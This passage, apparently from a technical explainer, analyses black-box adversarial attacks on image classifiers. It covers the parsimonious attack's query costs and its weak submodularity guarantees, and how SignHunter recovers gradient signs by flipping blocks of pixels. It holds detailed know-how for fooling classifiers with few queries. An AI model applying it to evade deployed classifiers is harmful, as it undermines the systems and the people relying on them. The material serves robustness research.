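Measuring all 192 gains before making the first flip would still be slow. The attack therefore divides the blocks into mini-batches of 64 and runs insertion and deletion on one mini-batch before moving to the next. The first flip can then come after about 64 queries instead of 192. However, the attack chooses the best block among 64 rather than among all 192, and it makes its early choices while the blocks in later mini-batches still have their old signs. Splitting the blocks increases the number of mini-batches to 12 after the first split and 48 after the second.

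The released code, *parsimonious blackbox attack* (Moon, An and Song, 2019), comes with a command for each of the paper's three main experiments:

| Experiment | Epsilon | Query budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8 (0-to-255 scale) | 20,000 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.05 (0-to-1 scale) | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 (0-to-1 scale) | 100,000 |

The only other setting in these commands is a switch for targeted attacks, so a user can run the attack without choosing a block size or a mini-batch size. Zheng and colleagues include a separate PyTorch version in BlackboxBench under the name ECO Attack.

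The query counts depend on when the attack checks for success, which remains unclear. An image submitted only to measure a gain may already fool the model. An attacker who checks the predicted class after each query can stop there, but checking only after an accepted flip may take dozens more queries. The pseudocode contains no test for success and runs until $F$ stops improving, and the instructions for the code don't mention when to check.

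### What each level costs

The attack has to measure every block at least once at each level. If a block is outside $S$, insertion measures it, and if it is inside, deletion does. The number of blocks is therefore a lower bound on the cost of a level. Every split multiplies this number by four, as the figures for ImageNet show:

| Block side on the 256-pixel grid | Approximate side in the image | Number of blocks | Minimum queries to finish this level |
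|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37 | 192 | 192 |
| 16 | 19 | 768 | 960 |
| 8 | 9 | 3,072 | 4,032 |
| 4 | 5 | 12,288 | 16,320 |
| 2 | 2 | 49,152 | 65,472 |
| 1 | 1 | 196,608 | 262,080 |

The last column adds up the levels so far. It leaves out the query for the starting image, the repeated measurements from the heap and the deletion gains of newly inserted blocks.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack on ImageNet can't finish the level with blocks of side 4, because the first three levels leave at most 5,968 queries, enough to measure fewer than half of the 12,288 blocks. An image that survives the attack has therefore been tested mainly against flips of fairly large squares and hardly at all against finer patterns. Even the targeted attack's budget of 100,000 isn't enough to measure every grid value individually. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so all three levels, with blocks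 of side 4, 2 and 1, could take as few as 4,032 queries. With a budget of 20,000, the attack can measure every pixel value individually and then repeat its search at that level.

Moon and colleagues report a median of 237 queries for successful untargeted attacks on ImageNet. That is 45 more than the minimum for the first level, so about half of the successful attacks ended during that level or soon after it.

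Most of the attacks probably ended during this level, because it likely takes well over 192 queries. Suppose that half the blocks in each mini-batch of 64 go into $S$ and that the heap works as well as it can. Each mini-batch then takes 64 queries for the first insertion gains, about 32 for repeated measurements and 32 for the deletion gains of the inserted blocks, which makes about 128 per mini-batch and 384 for the level. On this estimate, an attack that ends after 237 queries is still in its second mini-batch, and a third of the image's blocks have never been flipped. If fewer blocks go into $S$, the level takes fewer queries and the attack gets further.

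Large blocks were also enough for many of the CIFAR-10 images on which the attack succeeded. The median was 356 queries, with at most 164 of them on the second level, which has 768 blocks. Targeted attacks on ImageNet needed finer patterns. Their median of 5,373 queries is more than the minimum for the first three levels, so a typical attack was probably using blocks of side 8 or 4 when it succeeded.

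### How much the starting block size matters

Moon and colleagues present the lack of settings to tune as one of the main advantages of their attack. To test it, they ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet with starting blocks of side 32, 64 and 128 and compared the results with Bandits under different settings. For Bandits they varied three settings, with three values each:

| Attack | Setting | Values |
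|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious attack | Side of the starting blocks | 32, 64, 128 |
| Bandits | Exploration, δ | 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Bandits | Probe length, ζ | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
| Bandits | Tile setting | 25, 50, 100 |

The tile setting appears to be the number of tiles along each side of the image, since a value of 50 corresponds to the 6-pixel tiles of the original Bandits attack. The other two Bandits settings, the learning rate and the image step size, stayed at their original values.

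The parsimonious attack had a high success rate with all three block sizes, while Bandits varied more in both success rate and average number of queries. This held at every query limit up to the full budget. Moon and colleagues' plot covers only 92% to 100% success and 600 to 1,400 average queries, so the Bandits runs shown there still succeeded on most images.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. Bandits has 27 runs, one for each combination of three settings with three values each, while the parsimonious attack has only three, and a larger set of runs will usually show a wider spread. The Bandits exploration and probe settings also cover a wider range, with the largest value of each 100 times the smallest, compared with four times for the block side.

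More importantly, Moon and colleagues tested only larger starting blocks than usual, a change that adds few queries. Blocks of side 64 give 48 blocks to start with, and blocks of side 128 give 12. An attack that starts at 128 can therefore reach the usual 192 blocks after as few as 60 extra queries, and it may succeed before then. Starting with smaller blocks would be a harder test. There are 768 blocks at side 16 and 3,072 at side 8, so the attack would need many more queries just to measure each block once.

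"Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization" calls the starting block size the attack's only hyperparameter. The mini-batch size and the number of passes could also affect the result, but the paper keeps both fixed in all its experiments. The evidence that the attack needs little tuning is stronger across datasets than within this one test. The same mini-batch size, single pass and initial grid of 8 by 8 blocks per colour worked on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas the paper uses very different learning rates for Bandits on the two datasets.

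## Does greedy flipping come with a guarantee?

Lazy evaluation assumes that gains can only shrink, a property called submodularity. If this held exactly, local search would be guaranteed to reach at least a third of the highest loss at any vertex. It doesn't, so Moon and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that depends on how badly the network violates submodularity. With plausible numbers, the guaranteed minimum loss falls below zero, which is useless because the loss can't be negative.

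### The one-third bound

A set function $F$ is submodular if, for any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any block $b$ outside $B$,

$$\Delta(b \mid A) \ge \Delta(b \mid B)$$

Lamps in a dark hall behave this way: the more lamps are already on, the less extra floor a new one lights.

Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009), in *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions*, studied nonnegative submodular functions whose value may fall when the set grows. The attack needs this case because flipping the wrong block lowers the loss. The better-known bound for greedy insertion, about 63% of the best value, requires a function that never falls as the set grows. They showed that if $S$ is a local optimum, meaning that no single insertion or deletion can improve it, then either $S$ or its complement $V \setminus S$ has at least a third of the best value.

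The proof is short. Let $C$ be the best set. Adding several blocks to $S$ can't gain more than the sum of their separate gains, and none of those is positive. The same goes for removing blocks. So $F(S)$ is at least as large as both $F(S \cup C)$ and $F(S \cap C)$. Submodularity also gives

$$F(S \cup C) + F(V \setminus S) \ge F(C \setminus S) + F(V)$$

$$F(S \cap C) + F(C \setminus S) \ge F(C) + F(\emptyset)$$

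Since $F(V)$ and $F(\emptyset)$ aren't negative, we can drop them. Adding the two lines then leaves

$$2F(S) + F(V \setminus S) \ge F(C)$$

and $F(S)$ and $F(V \setminus S)$ can't both be less than a third of $F(C)$.

The guarantee of a third is modest. Feige and colleagues show that choosing each block by coin toss already achieves a quarter of the best value on average, and they give a small example in which local search gets exactly a third. *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (2015) describes a more elaborate search that guarantees two fifths. Feige and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more than half without exponentially many queries.

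Even reaching a local optimum can take a very long time, so their algorithm ignores tiny improvements. This weakens the guarantee only slightly and keeps the number of queries at most proportional to $n^3 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of blocks. For 192 blocks, $n^3 \log n$ is about 37 million. This is a worst-case figure, but it is far above the usual budget of 10,000 queries.

The bound also applies only to the loss, so an attack can meet it and still fail. Suppose the best vertex fools a two-class model with a loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the true class. At a third of that loss, 0.5, the true class has a probability of 0.61, so the model still classifies the input correctly.

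Targeted attacks have a further problem because their objective, $-L(x', t)$, is negative. Moon and colleagues mention the standard remedy of adding a constant, but a larger constant weakens the guarantee. If the targeted loss ranges from 0.1 to 12 over the vertices, adding 12 makes the best value 11.9, and a third of that corresponds to a loss of about 8. Adding 100 makes the best value 99.9, and a third of that is 33.3. Even the worst vertex then has a value of 88, so every vertex meets the guarantee. The attacker doesn't know the range in advance, so they can't pick the smallest constant that works.

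### Two pixels that break the assumption

Moon and colleagues show with two pixels that $F$ need not be submodular. Their classifier is logistic, both weights are −1, both pixel values start at 0, and epsilon is 1. The loss is then

$$f(x) = \log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$$

| Pixels at plus epsilon | Image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | 0.13 |
| First | (1, −1) | 0.69 |
| Second | (−1, 1) | 0.69 |
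| Both | (1, 1) | 2.13 |

Flipping the second pixel gains 0.57 if the first is still at −1, but 1.43 if the first has already flipped. This increase violates submodularity. Greedy insertion still reaches the best vertex by flipping one pixel and then the other.

With one weight changed to +1, the same calculation gives a second-pixel gain of −0.57 before the first flip and −1.43 after it. The gain falls, so this version is submodular. Submodularity fails when the two weights have the same sign. Among any three pixels with nonzero weights, at least two share a sign, so a logistic classifier that uses three or more pixels always violates it for at least one pair.

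### When do flips reinforce each other?

For a smooth loss, the change in one pixel's gain follows from the mixed second derivative, which measures how fast the slope for one pixel changes as the other pixel moves. Flipping pixel $j$ moves it by $2\epsilon$ and changes the slope for pixel $i$ by about $2\epsilon$ times the mixed derivative. Flipping pixel $i$ then multiplies that change of slope by another $2\epsilon$:

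$$\Delta(i \mid S \cup \{j\}) - \Delta(i \mid S) \approx 4\epsilon^2 \, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}$$

If the mixed derivative is positive, the two flips reinforce each other and submodularity fails. In the two-pixel example, the mixed derivative is 0.25 at the original image, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.0. The actual rise is 0.87 because the derivative is smaller away from the original image. For two blocks, the formula uses the sum of the mixed derivatives over all pairs with one pixel value in each block.

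Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out these derivatives for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. Let $W_{ik}$ be the slope of the score for class $k$ with respect to pixel $i$. Written out for one pair of pixels, their formula is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} = \sum_k p_k W_{ik} W_{jk} - \Big(\sum_k p_k W_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k W_{jk}\Big)$$

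This is the covariance of the two pixels' effects across the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is positive when both pixels tend to raise the same classes and lower the same others. Singla and colleagues also proved that when the model is very confident and there are many classes, the matrix of second derivatives is nearly a multiple of the gradient's outer product with itself. The mixed derivative then has the sign of $g_i g_j$, as in the logistic example. Neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes, so neighbouring blocks are likely to violate the condition.

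The formula holds only where the network is smooth. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, and *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) points out that these kinks keep the loss from being convex even though its second derivatives suggest it is. Flipping a block of a thousand pixel values may cross many kinks, and the gain from flipping another block can then increase or decrease.

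In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) measured how much the parts of a PGD perturbation help one another increase the strongest wrong class's lead over the true class. The average was positive on all four ImageNet networks, from 0.42 to 0.93, and they note that adjacent parts usually interact much more strongly than distant ones. Such mutual help violates submodularity when two changes have the same sign, but submodularity requires it when their signs are opposite. These averages suggest that violations are common, but they can't be converted into a figure for the attack of Moon and colleagues, which uses the loss instead of this lead and starts from a vertex.

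### The weakened bound

To measure how far a function is from submodular, Moon and colleagues borrow the submodularity index of Zhou and Spanos (2016), in *Causal meets Submodular*. For pairs of blocks it is

$$\lambda = \min_{A,\, b,\, c} \left(\Delta(b \mid A) - \Delta(b \mid A \cup \{c\})\right)$$

where $A$ is any set of blocks and $b$ and $c$ are two different blocks outside it. A submodular function has an index of zero or more. Otherwise the index is negative, and its size is the largest rise in any block's gain that flipping one other block can cause. In the two-pixel example it is −0.87.

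Theorem 1 of the paper then states that if $F$ is never negative and $S$ is a local optimum,

$$2F(S) + F(V \setminus S) \ge F(C) + \xi\lambda$$

$$\xi = \binom{|S \setminus C|}{2} + \binom{|C \setminus S|}{2} + |V \setminus (S \cup C)| \cdot |S| + |C \setminus S| \cdot |S \cap C|$$

The proof follows the classical one, but wherever the classical proof assumes that a gain shrinks, this one allows the gain to rise by up to $|\lambda|$. $\xi$ is the number of these allowances. By Corollary 1, the value of $S$ or its complement is at least a third of $F(C) + \xi\lambda$, provided this sum isn't negative.

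A small invented example shows why the original one-third guarantee no longer holds. With three blocks, A, B and D, the loss starts at 0.40. Flipping A or B alone lowers it to 0.30, flipping both raises it to 2.00, and flipping any set that includes D gives 0.10. Local search stops immediately because no single flip raises the loss. The reversed set contains D, so its loss is only 0.10. The result is therefore 0.40, a fifth of the best loss. Here $\xi$ is 1 and the index is −1.80, because flipping A changes B's gain from −0.10 to 1.70. The theorem guarantees only 0.07.

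### What the bound is worth with 192 blocks

The attack begins with 192 blocks. Suppose the search ends with 96 of them in $S$, the best set also has 96, and the two share 48. Then $\xi$ is

$$1{,}128 + 1{,}128 + 4{,}608 + 2{,}304 = 9{,}168$$

An index of only −0.001 therefore subtracts about 9.2 from the best loss. A loss of 9.2 corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.0001, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the best vertex drives the probability even lower. For a best loss of 5, it would guarantee nothing if some pair of blocks reinforced each other by more than about 0.00055 under some setting of the other blocks.

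The bound can guarantee nothing even when the search finds the best vertex. For example, a two-class linear classifier might give the true class a lead of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Flipping any one of the 192 blocks changes the lead by 0.063, downwards for half of them and upwards for the rest. Greedy insertion picks the 96 useful blocks and reaches the best vertex, where the lead is about −3 and the loss about 3.1. The index is close to −0.001, since near a lead of zero two similar flips reinforce each other by about $0.063^2 \times 0.25$. $\xi$ is 9,216, slightly more than before, because the third term stays large when $S$ equals $C$. The theorem therefore subtracts about 9 from 3.1, which makes the bound negative.

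Greedy search succeeds here because flipping other blocks changes the size of each block's gain but never its sign. This condition is unrelated to submodularity. When it holds, a block that helps will help whichever other blocks are flipped, so local search can't get stuck before the best vertex. Search can get stuck when a block is harmful alone but useful together with another, like A and B in the three-block case. In a real network some signs will change, but the PGD runs on CIFAR-10 suggest that many slopes keep their sign across much of the ball.

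Using smaller blocks doesn't improve the bound. Splitting every block into four makes $\xi$ about 16 times as large if the sets overlap in the same proportions. The reinforcement between two old blocks is now a sum over 16 pairs of new ones, so the strongest new pair must account for at least a sixteenth of it. The product $\xi\lambda$ therefore weakens the bound at least as much as before.

An attacker also couldn't easily find the index. Zhou and Spanos say it is hard to compute directly, though they add that a lower bound is enough for a guarantee. With 192 blocks there are 18,336 pairs, and testing them all for one choice of $A$ would take more than 18,000 queries. The test could prove that the guarantee is empty but couldn't rule that out, since another choice of $A$ might be worse. Moon and colleagues don't report the index for any network.

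A different measure might give a more useful result. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) uses a ratio between the separate gains and the joint gain, and extends it to functions that can fall as the set grows. For functions that never fall, the guarantee shrinks smoothly as the ratio falls, with no penalty that grows with the number of pairs. However, the guarantee is for a randomised greedy search, so it doesn't carry over directly to this attack.

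### What lazy evaluation loses

*Submodlib* (2022), which describes a software library for these algorithms, warns that lazy greedy search works only for functions guaranteed to be submodular.

On a neural network, a stored gain that is too low may affect only the order of the flips, making it worse. Suppose block B has a stored gain of 0.30 and block C has one of 0.05, but inserting block A has raised C's true gain to 0.50. The attack measures B again, still finds 0.30, and inserts it because the heap lists C at only 0.05. The attack inserts C later, but the queries it spends before then may matter when the budget is short.

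A stored gain below zero can do more harm. Say the two blocks left in the heap are D at −0.02 and E at −0.05, and E's true gain has risen to 0.40. The attack measures D again and gets −0.02, which is higher than E's stored value. It then stops without measuring E, although flipping E would have raised the loss.

This affects the only result that Moon and colleagues prove without assuming submodularity, which is that full local search ends at a local optimum if it runs until no insertion or deletion helps. The proof relies on current gains, but with lazy evaluation a pass can end while a useful flip remains, as with E. Repeating the passes until one changes nothing would restore the result, because each pass starts by measuring all its blocks again. But the attack doesn't repeat its passes at the same block size, and it often stops even earlier. So neither the theorem nor the weaker claim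 about local optima covers the attack as Moon and colleagues run it.

### How the losses compare with PGD's

They had no guarantee, so they compared the losses that vertex search and PGD reached on 100 random images, using the same CIFAR-10 network whose PGD endpoints they had plotted. Greedy insertion generally did about as well as PGD, and local search did slightly better.

This is much better than a third of the best loss, if PGD's result is anywhere near the best. Nobody knows the true maximum for these images, but PGD's result is a reasonable benchmark because Mądry and colleagues found that its results clustered tightly when they restarted it many times. A search that often got stuck in poor local optima would have fallen well short of PGD's result.

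The experiment tests how good the final vertices are, but Moon and colleagues don't say how many queries the searches used or what block size they started from. It also covers only one network, whose adversarial training probably makes the loss smoother, which would weaken the interactions between blocks. They don't give a matching comparison of losses for the undefended Inception v3 network, where flips may interact more strongly.

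## How does SignHunter find gradient signs by flipping ever smaller parts of the image?

The parsimonious attack keeps remeasuring its blocks because one flip can change the gain from another. SignHunter instead flips each block once at each block size and undoes the flip only if the loss falls. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly were trying to recover the signs of the gradient at the original image, whereas Moon and colleagues were looking for the best vertex. If the loss is linear inside the ball, both searches have the same answer.

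### The gradient sign estimation problem

Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image and $q$ any sign vector. The directional derivative along $q$ is

$$D_q L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, g_i$$

The gradient sign estimation problem is to find the $q$ that maximizes this sum using a limited number of loss queries. The solution is $q^* = \text{sign}(g)$, the sign vector that FGSM uses.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also describe the problem as minimising the Hamming distance between $q$ and $q^*$, the number of positions where the two differ. Both descriptions have the same solution but can rank other sign vectors differently. If the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −4), the signs (+, −, +, +) are wrong in one place and give a sum of 2, while (+, +, −, −) are wrong in two places but give a larger sum, 4.

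The search is manageable because each sign affects only its own term, as in the linear program behind FGSM. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call this property separability. The attacker therefore has $n$ separate choices between plus and minus.

An attack also doesn't need every sign to be right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested this with a noisy FGSM, extending the partial-sign experiment of Ilyas and colleagues from ImageNet to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ranked the pixel values by gradient magnitude, gave the highest-ranked ones the correct sign and set the rest at random. With correct signs for the top 30%, a single step fooled each of the three networks on about 70% of 1,000 images.

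Counting the random signs that happened to be correct, roughly 65% of all the signs were right in this test. The steepest 30% of slopes also make up about 58% of the sum of absolute slopes, if the slopes follow a bell curve around zero. An attacker doesn't know where the steep slopes are, but a search that maximises the directional derivative favours them anyway, because a wrong sign there lowers the derivative more. The result depends on the L-infinity limit, though. Under an L2 limit, the misclassification rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much lower.

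### Halves, quarters and single values

SignHunter begins with a random sign vector $s$ and queries the image $x + \epsilon s$. It then flips all the signs at once and queries the result. It keeps the flip if the loss is at least as high as before and reverses it otherwise. Next it does the same with the signs for each half of the pixel values in turn, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, down to single values. The attacker needs to store only the current signs and the best loss so far.

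Each block is a run of consecutive entries in the list of pixel values, whereas the parsimonious attack uses squares. If the software lists an image row by row, a large block is a horizontal band of the image and a small one is part of a single row.

The gradient (3, −1, 2, −4) illustrates the whole procedure. The search starts with every sign set to +1. The loss is linear in this example, so we can use the directional derivative in place of the loss.

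| Signs flipped | Signs tried | Directional derivative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | + + + + | 0 | – |
| All four | − − − − | 0 | Keep |
| First half | + + − − | 4 | Keep |
| Second half | + + + + | 0 | Undo |
| First value | − + − − | −2 | Undo |
| Second value | + − − − | 6 | Keep |
| Third value | + − + − | 10 | Keep |
| Fourth value | + − + + | 2 | Undo |

The search ends with the signs (+, −, +, −), which match the gradient's signs and give the highest possible value, 3 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 10. The first flip left the value unchanged, but the search kept it because ties count as successes.

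Each SignHunter query depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas NES probes in fresh random directions at every step. O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili's *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, the 2020 ICLR version of the paper, describes this adaptive construction near the top of its abstract. It adds that the attack can characterise adversarial subspaces, the sets of directions in which a model is vulnerable, better than directions aligned with the true gradient can. The main comparison with other attacks is the same as in the 2019 preprint. The basic method also appears to be the same, since a summary of the ICLR paper, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity*, still describes flipping and reverting signs based on separability.

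Guessing signs at random would be far less efficient than SignHunter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, proved that enough random sign vectors will include one that points roughly along the gradient, but the number in their bound grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a normal approximation suggests that an attacker would need nearly 50 million random vectors for an even chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient. If the loss is linear and the slopes are independent draws from a normal distribution, SignHunter reaches a cosine of about 0.12 after 128 queries, when it has finished flipping blocks of 48 values.

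### The guarantee against FGSM

The number of flips doubles with each level, so a full search takes

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil} = 2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1} - 1$$

flips, plus one query for the starting vector. If $n$ is a power of two, this makes exactly $2n$ queries. For other sizes the formula can give almost $4n$, because the pseudocode rounds block lengths up and some blocks at the end of the list are then empty. An implementation that skips the empty blocks needs a little more than $2n$ queries.

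| Dataset | Pixel values | Queries by the formula | Queries without empty blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2,048 | 1,609 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 6,656 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 268,203 | 1,048,576 | 607,213 |

Theorem 3 of the preprint states that after the number of queries in the formula, SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM, as long as finite differences approximate the directional derivative well. The proof uses only the last level, where the attack flips each pixel value alone. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are two sign vectors that differ only at pixel value $i$. All other terms cancel when we subtract one directional derivative from the other, so

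$$|g_i| = \frac{|D_u L - D_v L|}{2}$$

and whichever vector has the higher directional derivative has the correct sign at $i$. After the last level every sign is correct, and the attacker has the FGSM image without ever having seen the gradient.

On ImageNet, the theorem doesn't apply to the attack as people run it, because SignHunter never gets as far as flipping single values. With a budget of 10,000 queries, it finishes the level with blocks of 66 values and gets through less than a quarter of the next one. Successful attacks usually end much earlier, after 579 queries on average, when the blocks still have 524 values each. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the full search fits within the budget.

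### A probe of the full epsilon

The theorem's condition on finite differences is hard to meet. A finite difference approximates the slope at the original image when the step is small, but SignHunter's step equals epsilon, the largest change the attack allows to any pixel. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set both to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on ImageNet, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and to 12 on CIFAR-10, where they range from 0 to 255.

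The finite difference subtracts the same $L(x, y)$ and divides by the same $\epsilon$ for every sign vector, so it ranks sign vectors in the same order as their losses. SignHunter therefore compares losses at vertices, as the parsimonious attack does. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly note that the proof requires only a correct ranking, so it still holds if the loss curves without changing the order of the sign vectors.

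A curved loss can also change the order, and then the guarantee fails. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the losses at its vertices follow

$$L(x + \epsilon q, y) = 0.7 + 0.07 \, q_1 + 0.03 \, q_2 + 0.2 \, q_1 q_2$$

If the same formula holds between the vertices, both slopes at the original image are positive, so FGSM raises both values and gets a loss of 1.00. Suppose SignHunter starts with the first value up and the second down, where the loss is 0.54. Flipping both values gives 0.46, so SignHunter undoes the flip. Flipping only the first value gives 0.80, so it keeps that change. Flipping the second then lowers the loss to 0.46, so it undoes that flip too. The search ends at 0.80 with both signs wrong.

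The curve can also help SignHunter. If the last term is −0.2 instead of +0.2, the slopes at the original image are unchanged, so FGSM makes the same move but reaches a loss of only 0.60. SignHunter reaches at least 0.86 from any starting point because it compares losses at the vertices themselves. A large probe therefore makes SignHunter a worse estimator of the gradient's signs but possibly a better attack. A large probe also makes differences between losses larger and easier to measure, which matters when a model returns rounded scores.

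Real networks are not linear over the ball, as the interactions between blocks in the previous section suggest, so the theorem is best read as a check that the algorithm makes sense in the simplest case. If SignHunter beats FGSM on a real network, it does so either because the loss is close enough to linear or because comparing vertices directly corrects for some of the curvature.

### Large blocks against single flips

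The theorem gives no reason to start with large blocks. As Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out, an attacker could begin with any sign vector and flip the signs one at a time, which recovers every sign after $n + 1$ queries. SignHunter needs about twice as many queries to recover all the signs, but it recovers many of them early.

The extra queries are redundant if the loss is exactly linear. In the example, flipping all four signs left the directional derivative unchanged, so the contributions of the two halves had to cancel. Flipping the first half raised the derivative by 4, so flipping the second half had to lower it by 4, and the attacker could have skipped that query. The same is true of every pair of blocks split from one larger block, and skipping the second query in each pair brings the total back to $n + 1$. On a real network, the loss may not behave as predicted, so these queries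 are a safeguard.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give a case in which flipping large blocks works extremely well. All slopes are equally steep, and the starting vector has the correct signs in its first half and the wrong signs in its second. The first flip reverses the whole vector, which makes the first half wrong and the second half right and leaves the loss unchanged. The next flip corrects the first half. SignHunter has all the signs after three queries and needs a fourth to test the second half. Flipping one value at a time would take 268,204 queries for an Inception v3 image.

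The opposite case is a block whose slopes cancel. With the gradient (3, −3, 2, −2) and all signs starting at +1, flipping all four signs has no effect, and neither does flipping either half. SignHunter makes no progress in its first four queries and needs all eight, while flipping one sign at a time would need five. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation. They note that both SignHunter and RayS, a related label-only attack, quickly lose efficiency as the number of pixel values grows.

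For a linear loss, there's a simple expression for how much cancellation costs. Flipping a block reverses its contribution to the directional derivative, so by the end of a level each block has whichever of its two orientations contributes more. If $n$ is a power of two and $s$ is the starting vector, the directional derivative at the end of a level is

$$\sum_{\text{blocks } B} \Big| \sum_{i \in B} s_i \, g_i \Big|$$

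In the worked example, the formula gives 0 for the single block of four, 2 + 2 = 4 for the halves and 3 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 10 for single values, which agrees with the table. The earlier levels bring gains sooner, but they don't appear in the formula, so the attack would end up with the same value at any given level if it had started there.

Flipping large blocks is a good use of the early queries even when most of the slopes in a block cancel, because what remains is still larger than a single slope. Suppose all slopes are equally steep and their signs are random and independent. On ImageNet, SignHunter would then reach about 10% of the maximum directional derivative after about 8,000 queries, compared with about 3% for flipping single values. Single flips would catch up only after about $n/\pi$ queries, which is roughly 85,000 on ImageNet and 250 on MNIST.

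Real gradients suit block flipping better than random ones because neighbouring slopes tend to share a sign. Liu and colleagues confirmed that this similarity persists when they keep only the signs. But the formula also contains the starting signs, so the similarity helps only if the starting signs within a block match too. An all-plus start meets this condition, but the random start in SignHunter's pseudocode doesn't if it draws each sign independently. On average, half the starting signs in each block are then wrong, whatever the gradient looks like, and flipping the whole block makes as many signs wrong as it corrects.

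This makes the published query counts somewhat surprising. With an independent random start and a linear loss, SignHunter would have gained only 2% or 3% of the maximum after 512 queries on ImageNet, yet successful attacks took an average of 579 queries. In the test by Ilyas and colleagues that fooled the network on more than 60% of images, the correct signs accounted for about 20% of the maximum. Most likely, the tested code started from a more uniform sign vector than the one in the pseudocode, though a strongly curved loss could also explain some of the difference.

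The same point applies to an artificial loss that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used to tune the rival attacks. The loss is higher for images closer to mid-grey, so every slope is negative in a bright region and positive in a dark one. SignHunter did very well on it without tuning. They attribute this to most slopes sharing a sign and to the best allowed image lying on the boundary, where SignHunter searches. Large regions where the slopes share a sign are close to the best case for flipping in blocks, provided that the starting signs are uniform too.

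### Counting the wrong signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried two other ways to find the signs. The first relies on the Hamming distance. Imagine that, instead of the loss, each query returned the number of wrong signs in the submitted vector. An attacker could then find all the signs with at most $n$ queries by solving a system of linear equations. No method could guarantee success with fewer than

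$$\frac{n}{\log_2(n + 1)}$$

queries, a bound they take from earlier work by Vaishampayan. The reason is that each answer is one of $n + 1$ possible numbers and so carries at most $\log_2(n + 1)$ bits of information, while the attacker needs $n$ bits, one for each sign.

The lower bound is 82 queries for MNIST, 266 for CIFAR-10 and about 14,900 for ImageNet. It rules out faster methods but doesn't show that any method is that fast, although the preprint's abstract presents it as a guarantee of lower query complexity. On ImageNet the bound exceeds the usual budget of 10,000 queries, so an attack that succeeds within that budget must do so with many signs still wrong.

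A real model returns the loss, which the attacker has to convert into a number of wrong signs. If $H$ is the Hamming distance, the directional derivative is

$$D_q L = n \, \bar{g}_+ - (\bar{g}_+ + \bar{g}_-) \, H$$

where $\bar{g}_+$ is the average steepness of the slopes with correct signs in $q$ and $\bar{g}_-$ the average for those with wrong signs. The attacker doesn't know either average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly estimate both from a sample of pixel values, flipping each one alone to find its sign and steepness.

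This gives the exact count if all slopes are equally steep, but otherwise the count can be wrong. In the worked example, the average steepness is 2.5. An attacker who used it for both averages would calculate 1.2 wrong signs for (+, +, −, −), which has two, and 1.6 for (+, −, +, +), which has one, so the vector with more wrong signs would look better. In tests on linear functions with 5 or 10 inputs, the error reached about half the number of inputs.

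Maurer's search, a published method for finding a hidden code from Hamming distances, was sensitive to such errors. On an 80-sign test problem with equally steep slopes, it built its sample in 21 queries and found the whole code with one more. With two different steepnesses, it stopped after 51 queries with four wrong signs on average, or 95% correct. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly concede that this is not bad for 80 signs, and the noisy FGSM experiment suggests that an attack could do very well with that accuracy. But the search did worse on a harder problem, a quadratic function of seven inputs. It ended with about three wrong signs, hardly better than guessing, while SignHunter found all seven signs within 14 queries.

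Their other alternative uses the Gray code, an ordering of all $2^n$ sign vectors in which each vector differs from the next by a single sign. Neighbours in this ordering have similar directional derivatives, so a search can divide the ordering into sections, test one vector from each and search the promising sections more closely. This kind of search is called optimistic because it treats each section as possibly containing the best vector until there is evidence against it. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove a bound on how far the result can be from the best value after a given number of steps.

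On the seven-input function, the Gray-code search also found every sign, but it was slower than SignHunter. The SignHunter paper attributes this to the Gray-code method's global search over all $2^n$ vectors. The Gray-code ordering also hides much of the structure that separability provides, because two vectors that differ by one sign can be at opposite ends of the line, even though neighbors also differ by one sign. SignHunter always compares vectors that differ in one block, regardless of their Gray-code positions.

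All these comparisons use small artificial functions. They give good reasons to prefer SignHunter for images, where slopes vary and $n$ is large, but they don't rule out a better, error-tolerant search based on Hamming distances. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly leave that question for later work.

### Restarting after the last level

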